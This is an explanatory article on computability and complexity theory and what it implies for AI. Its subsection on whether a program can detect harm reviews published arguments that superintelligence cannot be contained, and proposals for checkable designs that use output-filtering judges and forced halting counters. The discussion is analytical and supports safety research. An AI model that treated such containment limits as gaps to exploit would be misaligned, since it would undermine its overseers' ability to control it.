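# The theory of computation and whether its limits bound the future of artificial intelligence

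## What does the theory of computation say can and cannot be computed?

The theory of computation is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what step-by-step procedures can achieve. It has two main parts. Computability theory covers whether any procedure can solve a given problem, however long it runs. Complexity theory covers how much time, memory or other resources solvable problems require. AI systems are programs, so the theorems of both parts apply to them as they do to any other software.

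An algorithm is a procedure so explicit that a machine can follow it without judgement. In this field, a "problem" is a question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as "is this number prime?", and an algorithm solves it only if it answers correctly on every input. Finding the shortest route through one particular set of towns solves only one instance of a problem.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave an exact definition of a procedure. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head. For that symbol and the machine's current state, the rules determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine with two states can determine whether a row of 1s has an even length. It starts in the state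 "even", moves right one cell at a time, and switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1. It stops when it reaches a blank cell, and its state at that point is the answer.

No known computer, not even a quantum computer, can solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that every effective procedure has an equivalent Turing machine. It is not a theorem, because "effective procedure" is an informal notion, but researchers rely on it whenever they conclude that no program can solve a problem because no Turing machine can.

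### Measuring running time

Complexity theorists count steps rather than seconds, and express the count as a function of n, the length of the input. They usually use the worst case, which is the number of steps needed for the hardest input of each length. The even-or-odd machine needs about n steps. Comparing every item in a list with every other item takes about n² steps, and trying every setting of n on-off switches takes about 2^n steps. The notation O(n²) means "at most some fixed multiple of n², once n is large".

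*The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) uses n² and 2^n to show how polynomial growth, where n is raised to a fixed power, differs from exponential growth, where n is the exponent. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare as follows.

| n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
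| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

If the machine becomes a million times faster, the longest input the n² method can handle in 13 days grows from about 33 million to about 33 billion. That is a thousand times longer, because a thousand squared is a million. The longest input for the 2^n method grows only from 50 to about 70, because each extra unit of n doubles the work and a million is about 2^20. A second millionfold improvement would raise it to about 90.

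### P, NP and a formula to check by hand

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length. This definition is appealing partly because it hardly depends on the machine. Rewriting an ordinary computer program for a Turing machine slows it down by at most a polynomial factor, so a problem in P on one is in P on the other.

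NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula made of three-part clauses true. Here is a small case with three variables:

(x or y or z) and (x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)

Suppose someone proposes setting x and y to true and z to false. The first two clauses hold because x is true, the third because y is true, and the fourth because z is false, so the formula can be made true. Checking this took one pass through the formula.

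Finding the answer without a proposed assignment is a different task. Three variables have eight possible assignments, and each clause above rules out a different one (the first fails only when x, y and z are all false). The four clauses therefore leave four assignments. Adding clauses for the four remaining combinations of x, y, z and their negations would rule those out too, and the answer would become no. Counting clauses works here only because the formula is tiny. With 100 variables there are 2^100 assignments, and each clause rules out an eighth of them, but the eighths overlap in complicated ways.

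A satisfying assignment is a short certificate that the answer is yes, and anyone can check it, but nobody knows a kind of certificate for a no answer that is always short. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a list of places fits within a given distance. A short enough tour proves that the answer is yes, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is no.

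Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can solve a problem quickly can also check an answer quickly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. A problem with no known fast algorithm may still turn out to have one. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, but it was 2002 before three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is in P. No one has found a comparably fast way to factor numbers on ordinary computers. Multiplying two primes is quick, but recovering two 97-digit primes from their product once took 80 processors five months.

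### Reductions and NP-completeness

A reduction translates one problem into another so that solving the second solves the first. The Clique problem is to determine whether a network contains a group of a given size in which every two members are linked. We can translate the formula above into a Clique problem by drawing one point for each term in each clause, twelve in all, and linking two points if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and "not x" do.

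If an assignment satisfies the formula, picking one true term from each clause gives four points that are all linked to one another. For the assignment checked earlier, these are x, x, y and "not z". Conversely, any four points that are all linked to one another come from different clauses and don't conflict, so making them all true satisfies the formula. A fast algorithm for Clique would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

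A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, and Leonid Levin reached an equivalent result independently in the Soviet Union. The proof expresses the run of a checking program as a formula. Variables record what each memory cell holds at each step, and clauses force each step to follow from the one before. The formula then has a satisfying assignment exactly when some proposed solution would pass the check.

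Researchers have since found many NP-complete problems, some in unexpected places, such as board games. Examples in Bill Gasarch's post *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) include deciding whether the next player in a Settlers of Catan position can win immediately and whether a checkers player has a move that forces the opponent to win. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would put all of NP in P.

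### Memory and circuits

PSPACE is the class of problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, because a program can try every assignment in turn and reuse the same memory for each. Two-player games often give rise to problems in PSPACE. White can win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move such that, for every reply, and so on until White wins, so a single winning move is not a certificate that is easy to check.

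In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow mentions a recent addition to his introductory course, the theorem that any computation of t steps can run in about √(t log t) memory. For a million steps, that is a few thousand memory cells, up to a constant factor, though running the computation in so little memory may take far longer.

A circuit, another model of computation, is a fixed network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that computes a function on inputs of one length. Handling inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to time when all the gates work in parallel. Every polynomial-time algorithm translates into a family of polynomial-size circuits, so a proof that some problem in NP has no such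 family would show that P ≠ NP. Algebraic circuits replace the logical gates with addition and multiplication, and compute polynomials instead of yes-or-no answers.

### Limits proved without conditions

Only some claims that a problem is hard are theorems that rest on no unproven assumptions. The best known of these theorems concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program answers it correctly on every input, however long it runs. Any supposed halting-tester must fail on a program built to do the opposite of what the tester predicts. The problem remains undecidable even for programs that start with a blank tape, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity. Some questions about winning the video game Braid are also undecidable, according to Gasarch in Computational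 Complexity.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It concerns problems that programs can solve, and it states, roughly, that a sufficiently larger time limit always lets programs solve more of them. Some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n², and some can be solved in exponential time but are not in P. One natural example of the latter is deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n-by-n board, without the rule that ends long games in a draw. This provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

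Better programming cannot get around either theorem, but the theorems apply to few everyday problems. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that complexity theorists lack the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a given kind needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or circuit size. For 3-SAT, route planning and scheduling, researchers have only weaker results.

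### Limits that hold only if a conjecture does

A conditional lower bound is a theorem that a problem needs at least a certain amount of time if a particular conjecture is true. The usual proof is a reduction, which turns any faster algorithm for the problem into an algorithm that would disprove the conjecture.

P ≠ NP is too weak an assumption for many of these theorems. It would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT but still allow one that takes n^(log n) steps, which is far below exponential. Researchers who wanted sharper bounds adopted two stronger conjectures, which Fortnow states in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

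The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case. The constant may be small, so ETH is consistent with the already known algorithms that solve 3-SAT in about 1.31^n, or 2^(0.39n), steps.

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, the same problem with up to k terms in each clause. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). If ε is 0.01, for example, there would be some clause length for which no algorithm runs in time 2^(0.99n). So as clauses get longer, the best algorithm's advantage over trying all 2^n assignments would shrink towards zero.

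SETH implies ETH. If ETH failed, 3-SAT would have algorithms running in time 2^(δn) for every δ > 0. A known reduction splits a k-SAT formula into a manageable number of sparse formulas and rewrites each as 3-SAT with only a constant factor more variables. k-SAT would therefore have equally fast algorithms for every fixed k, so SETH would fail too.

Many results depend on the two hypotheses. Looking for a clique of k members among n people by trying every group takes about n^k steps, and under ETH no method does substantially better as k grows. Under SETH, no algorithm that searches n lists of bits for two that never have a 1 in the same position can be substantially faster than n² steps, even if the lists are only slightly longer than log n. The same limit applies to computing the edit distance between two texts of length n, which is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn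 one into the other. The paper's title, quoted in *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), includes the condition: "Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)".

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that ETH, and therefore SETH, is false. Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote about it on the Computational Complexity blog on 28 October, but he considered it safe to treat ETH as false. Theorems that assume either hypothesis remain correct as if-then statements. A refutation removes the reason for believing their conclusions, though Fortnow points out that those conclusions may still be true.

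A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically speed up all of NP, because reductions can lengthen the input. If a problem of size n becomes a formula with n² variables, an algorithm only slightly better than exponential in the number of variables may be slower than the existing method for the original problem. Fortnow explains that the announced algorithm therefore gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^n time.

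### Limits that are only conjectured

No one has proved that P ≠ NP. Two AI laboratories released proofs of an algebraic analogue on 23 November 2026. The next day, Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP remained "far out of reach for man or machine".

The evidence that satisfiability has no polynomial-time algorithm is circumstantial. Gasarch gives two reasons for believing it in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The first is that many people have tried to find such an algorithm and failed. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that if one existed, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm too.

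His notes apply the same test to 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The well-known method takes n² steps. People had also tried and failed to lower that exponent, and researchers widely believed that no algorithm could. But only some 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM in this respect, and Gasarch regretted that no theorem like Cook and Levin's tied it to a whole class. By the time he published the notes, the AI company Anthropic had announced an algorithm with a slightly smaller exponent, which experts were still examining. Repeated failure to find an algorithm is weak evidence on its own that none exists. There is more evidence for P ≠ NP, though it remains unproven.

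Specialists' confidence has moved little. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his own at 97% before the reported refutation of ETH, 95% after it and 96% after the algebraic proofs. These are one complexity theorist's personal estimates. The small drop makes sense because the new 3-SAT algorithm is still very far from polynomial.

### What a complexity class leaves out

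Membership in P or NP describes how worst-case computing time grows as inputs get longer, but people solving actual problems usually want to know other things as well.

The theory compares how fast running times grow and ignores constant factors. A method that takes a trillion times n steps grows more slowly than one that takes n², yet it is slower on every input shorter than a trillion. For multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices), the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a method with an exponent of about 2.25 among OpenAI's claims of October 2026, but the blogger thezvi reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody had yet found a case where it is faster in practice. The class P also allows algorithms that take n^100 steps, which no one could run.

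Typical inputs may be far easier than the hardest ones. Average-case analysis measures the computing resources needed for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and NP-completeness alone implies nothing about those resources. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow tells his students that software now often solves or closely approximates practical instances of NP-complete problems, and that a proof of NP-completeness should be a starting point for trying other approaches.

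An approximate answer may take little computation even when the exact one takes a lot. According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's tour could be improved by less than 0.01 percent. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

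Approximation also has limits. The vertex cover problem asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. A simple method repeatedly picks a link that the set does not yet touch and adds both its ends. The best solution must contain at least one end of each link picked, so the method never uses more than twice the points needed. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity that a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed a factor below 145/144, or an excess of about 0.7%, would imply P = NP, even if it worked only on networks where no point has more than three links.

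Finally, a complexity class describes how much time or memory it takes to find an answer, not how useful the answer is. Ruling out the last 69 units of the Swedish tour took most of a year, although they were worth almost nothing to a traveller. Factoring a single number can be worth years of processor time if that number protects someone's messages. And a chess player needs to beat one opponent on a board of 64 squares, a task that theorems about n-by-n boards don't cover.

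## Are there problems that no AI could ever solve?

No AI could ever solve the halting problem, because AI systems are programs and no program can solve it. The same is true of most other general questions about what programs do. These results rule out a single program that is right about all of infinitely many cases, but they leave open whether someone can settle a particular case.

### The proof that the halting problem is undecidable

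Turing's proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a program, Tester, that takes the text of any program together with an input for it. Tester always finishes, and it correctly answers either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use Tester as a component of another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and follows three steps:

1. It runs Tester to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input.
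2. If the answer is "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, Tester is wrong whichever answer it gives. If Tester answers "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if Tester answers "runs forever", Contrary stops. The rest of Contrary is easy to write, so Tester cannot exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program stops on that text. The diagonal cells record whether each program stops on its own text. Contrary does the opposite in every case, so it differs from every row in at least one place. This contradicts the premise that the table contains every program.

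Tester's developer could add a special case for Contrary, but the amended Tester is a new program and will fail on a new Contrary built from it. A more intelligent Tester would fail too, because the proof applies to any program, including a neural network of any size.

The proof doesn't make any single case unsolvable. A given program either stops on a given input or runs forever, so either a program that just prints "stops" or one that just prints "runs forever" is correct. The difficulty is finding out which. If the original program does stop, running it for long enough will show this, but no general method can confirm that a program runs forever for every program that does.

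Undecidable problems also come up outside programming. In a Fortune article, the computer scientist Jie Wang gives the example of the domino problem, which Hao Wang formulated in 1961. The problem is to determine whether copies of a given set of tiles can cover an infinite grid so that touching edges match. No algorithm can do this correctly for every set of tiles.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs compute. A property is semantic if it depends only on the output a program gives for each input, not on its code. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property correctly for all programs.

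The proof reduces the halting problem to checking a property such as "prints the letter X on some input". For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that runs M on i, discards whatever M prints, and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when M halts on i, so a perfect test for this property would also solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties with a different final step.

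The theorem does not apply to questions about the code itself, such as its length, or about a limited run of the program. One can find out whether a program prints X within its first million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps. The theorem also does not rule out a checker that may answer "don't know". Many error-finding tools work this way, and they are useful as long as they don't give that answer too often.

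### Busy beaver numbers

The busy beaver numbers show that even a very small program can raise a question that nobody can answer. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can run, starting from a blank tape, before stopping. The longest such run is S(n). There are finitely many machines with n states, so S(n) is a definite number for every n.

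No program can compute S(n) for every n. A program that could would also solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because it could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and a machine that had not stopped by then never would. For the same reason, S(n) grows faster than any function that a program can compute, as Aaronson explains in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870*.

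Some individual values of the Busy Beaver function can still be proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but they couldn't rule out another five-state machine that runs longer before stopping. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that no one would ever prove the fifth. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, proved in 2024 that 47,176,870 is the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

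There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. Removing duplicates and machines that differ only in rules they never use leaves 181,385,789. The proof establishes whether each of these stops. Coq (now called Rocq), a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the whole argument.

The machines that stop were easy to identify, since a computer could run them until they stopped. For most of the others, the collaborators used programs called deciders to prove that they never stop. A typical decider looks for a set of configurations (the tape's contents, the head's position and the current state) that includes the starting one and no halting one. If every step from a configuration in the set leads to another in the set, the machine can never stop. No decider works for all machines, so the collaborators wrote several. Thirteen machines still needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a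 repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

The six-state case is much harder. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the longest known run comes from a machine found in June 2025 by a contributor with the pseudonym mxdys. Its length can be described using three towers of powers, each of the form 10 to the power 10 to the power 10 and so on. The first tower contains about eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. The machine stops after a number of steps roughly equal to the value of the third tower. Even the much smaller record from 2022 has more digits than there are atoms in the universe, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

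The main obstacle is that some six-state machines encode hard problems in number theory. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra stops if it ever has more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If the numbers behaved like coin tosses, the chance of this would be a decimal with more than 224 million zeros after the point, but nobody has proved that Antihydra never stops. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem.

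Researchers are still reducing the number of undecided six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) counts 1,214 at the end of February 2026, treating equivalent machines as one, and the site's count for 30 October is 608. AI systems have contributed to this work. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge used a system based on the Gemini language model to find rules describing the behaviour of 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, and to prove those rules in Lean. Whether the 11 machines stop is still unknown. Blanchard and colleagues predict, half-jokingly, that no one will ever prove the value of S(6), since Brady's prediction about S(5) turned out to be wrong.

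### Machines that set theory cannot settle

Antihydra may only be waiting for a clever proof. For some larger machines, the usual axioms of mathematics provably contain no proof to find.

*Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit* (Harper, 2026) recounts the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of deriving every mathematical truth mechanically from a fixed set of axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that this is impossible. His two incompleteness theorems apply to any system that is consistent (never leads to a contradiction), can express basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. The first states that some arithmetical truths have no proof in such a system, and the second that the system cannot prove its own consistency.

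The halting problem gives a short proof of a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements and could settle whether each program stops. A program could then generate the system's proofs one by one until it found the answer for any given case. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so every formal system that proves only true statements leaves some halting questions unsettled.

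Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. A Turing machine can search through every proof in ZF and stop if it finds one that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF cannot prove this, because the proof would establish ZF's own consistency. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(n) for any n at least as large as the number of states in that machine.

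*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest such machine had 432 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Four more records followed within two weeks in October 2026, at 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The discoverers of the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and the last three records each have a proof written with AI assistance for Rocq to check.

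The boundary therefore lies between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson had conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20), but he wrote in the comments on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower his estimate.

Stronger axioms can settle whether the 215-state machine stops, since some of them imply that ZF is consistent. But a consistent theory with those axioms cannot prove its own consistency either. The BusyBeaverWiki page lists a corresponding machine with 493 states for one much stronger theory. Some machines encode open problems that ZF may well be able to settle. For example, a 25-state machine stops exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false.

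### Can a program determine whether another will do harm?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to the control of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They imagine a checker that can determine whether running any program on any input would harm people. A controller would then block every harmful run and allow every other.

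No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running that program will harm people. The proof uses a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then harms people. It reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so a checker that could always tell whether it does harm could also tell whether T stops, which no program can do for every T and I. This is the proof of Rice's theorem applied to harm.

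The paper then assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and carry out a harmful action. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can contain it in every case, and that the best achievable result is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful.

The theorem is sound, but its implications for safety are weaker than the title suggests. It rules out a controller that blocks every harmful run and also allows every harmless one. A controller that only has to block harmful runs is possible, because it could refuse to run any program without a machine-checked proof of harmlessness. It would reject many harmless programs, but if its definition of harm were right, it would never allow a harmful run.

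Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a checker must simulate the program it examines. The busy beaver deciders are a counterexample, since they did not have to simulate a machine forever to prove that it would never halt. A safety proof can work the same way, by identifying a set of situations that includes the starting one and no harmful ones, and showing that no step leads out of the set.

The obvious reply to the paper is that developers need to verify only the system they intend to run, not every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that existing verification methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as input. They are partly right. If a system carries out whatever program its input contains, including harmful ones, then determining which inputs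 lead to harm is still undecidable. But this result depends on the system's design. A program that always prints "hello" is easy to verify for every input, even if it is written in a general-purpose language.

### Designing programs that can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) accept that no program can determine for every AI whether it is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They argue that developers should instead build systems from parts with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, each with a proof that it has those properties.

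Melo and colleagues' first example is an ordinary neural network. A single pass through it always finishes because it takes a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle test all 2^L inputs, but for 1,000 bits that is about 10^301 cases. The researchers therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a second program, the judge, which replaces any unacceptable output with a fixed, acceptable one. If the network and the judge always finish, every output that leaves the system meets the judge's standard.

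Loops can undo this guarantee. A language model adds to its text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never appear, so developers cap the length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own cap. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls as time passes, but unlike the counter, this guarantees stopping only if the system maximises the reward.

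Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops can still do damage before it stops. Someone also has to write the judge, which means defining acceptable behaviour precisely enough for a program to test it. They regard this as the main practical difficulty, and computability theory does not help solve it.

Guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable only if the length of the input is also limited. For any Turing machine T, one can write a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program finishes on every input, but determining whether it ever outputs 1 means determining whether T ever stops.

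The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. A machine with M bits of memory and no outside input has only 2^M possible configurations, so if it runs for longer than 2^M steps, it must have repeated one and will never stop. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a computer would take a much larger one, but checking a single run needs little extra memory beyond an M-bit counter. The main obstacle is time, because the limit for one megabit of memory is about 2^1,000,000 steps.

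*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that assuming finite hardware does not make alignment verifiable either. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. The result concerns a guarantee that covers all finite hardware configurations at once. For one computer with a fixed amount of memory, the question is still decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

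### Other impossibility results

Researchers have cited many results as limits on AI, including the halting problem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts these results into five categories.

| Category | Where the limit comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Programs and formal systems cannot settle every question they can express | The halting problem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorems |
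| Indistinguishability | Different causes can produce the same data | Behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences |
| Induction | Many hypotheses fit the same finite experience | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method performs equally well |
| Trade-offs | Some desirable goals conflict | Arrow's theorem, that no voting system meets a short list of reasonable conditions |
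| Intractability | Time, memory and other resources are limited | Problems that take exponential time |

The results vary in strength. Brcic and Yampolskiy class Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem as proven, and note that it follows from Rice's theorem. They don't count the claims that advanced AI must be unexplainable or incomprehensible as proven, partly because those arguments treat an explanation as a mathematical proof. They conclude that the results on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. Researchers can still gather a great deal of evidence short of certainty, and can still prove things about particular systems.

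The survey includes Yampolskiy's proof that humans cannot fully control a superior intelligence. The proof relies on self-defeating commands, such as "disobey this order." Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's attempts at self-control.

### Do humans escape these limits?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds to be more than machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. In outline, it has four steps:

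1. Suppose a machine can establish exactly the same mathematical statements as a human mathematician. Some formal system F then captures all of them.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.

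The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture all of the mathematician's reasoning, so the mathematician would have to know that their own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. In 1960, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier form of the argument.

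People do not know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, based his account of arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, as Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes that people correct when they notice them. But a program can also withdraw a statement after finding an error. Penrose had in mind what mathematicians could establish in principle, once they had corrected their mistakes. Those results may well be consistent, but the argument works only if mathematicians know that they are.

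Mathematicians who believe that the 215-state machine never stops rely on their confidence in ZF, which has been used for a century without a known contradiction. A programmer can add "ZF is consistent" to the axioms of a theorem-proving program, which could then prove that the machine never stops. Both the mathematicians and the program rely on an assumption that they have not derived from ZF.

Gödel's theorems concern what a consistent formal system can prove. The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* suggests that they may limit language models too, since the probability theory behind these models is a formal system. But language models, like people, are not always consistent. The theorems apply more directly to the logic of a proof checker such as Lean, and they limit what it can verify in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

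Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, arguing that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that humans can never solve. Nobody has shown which is true. Penrose believes that the brain relies on physical processes that no Turing machine can simulate, but no experiment has identified one. If everything the brain does is computable, the halting problem and Rice's theorem limit humans in the same way as AI.

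Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's 1948 observation that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Predicting what such a person will do in every possible case is therefore as undecidable as predicting what a program will do. Human mathematicians have also shown no ability to get around undecidability. The volunteers who worked out which five-state machines stop used deciders and individual proofs, and neither they nor any AI system has yet determined whether Antihydra stops.

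## If P ≠ NP, how much does that limit an AI in practice?

If P ≠ NP, no program can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem exactly in polynomial time. Few practical tasks require this, so it limits AI less than it may seem to. Programs already solve many large instances exactly, come very close to the best answer on others, and do well on the kinds of input that arise in nature and industry. Cryptography is the main exception, because people deliberately choose hard instances for it.

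### What P = NP would give

In 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann, asking how many steps a machine would need to determine whether a logical statement has a proof of length n. If the number grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Complexity theorists now regard the letter as an early statement of the P versus NP question.

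Checking a formal proof takes polynomial time, so the question "does this statement have a proof of at most n symbols?" is in NP. If P = NP, some polynomial-time algorithm answers it, and we can use the same algorithm to find the proof one digit at a time. If a proof exists and proofs are written in 0s and 1s, we can ask whether there is one that starts with 0. If there isn't, the first digit must be 1. We then ask about the second digit, and so on. A proof of a million digits takes about a million questions.

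Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* suggests that an answer of P = NP would in effect solve the other six Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. This assumes that those problems have proofs short enough for an algorithm to find. P = NP would not help with statements that have no proof, such as those that set theory cannot settle.

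Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity (2020) that if P = NP, learning would also become easy, because a computer could find the smallest program consistent with the data. Suppose the data are photographs labelled "cat" or "no cat". Deciding whether some circuit with at most s gates labels them all correctly is a problem in NP, since anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on each photograph. If P = NP, a computer could quickly find the smallest such circuit by trying s = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

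A small circuit that fits a lot of data will probably label new photographs correctly too, because there are relatively few small circuits. Descriptions of 1,000 bits can specify at most 2^1000 circuits. If a circuit mislabels at least 1% of photographs, the chance that it labels 70,000 random ones correctly is at most 0.99^70,000, or about 1 in 2^1015. The chance that even one circuit this small and this inaccurate fits all the data is therefore at most about 1 in 2^15, or 1 in 30,000.

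Training a neural network is a rough substitute for this search. Developers usually fix the network's structure and adjust only the strengths of its connections, so the result is unlikely to be the smallest circuit that fits the data. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1994 that a general method for finding the smallest circuit, or even the smallest neural network with a limited number of layers, could be used to factor large numbers and break common codes. If those codes are secure, no efficient learning method works on all data. Training still works well on photographs and text, where patterns aren't hidden the way they are in coded messages.

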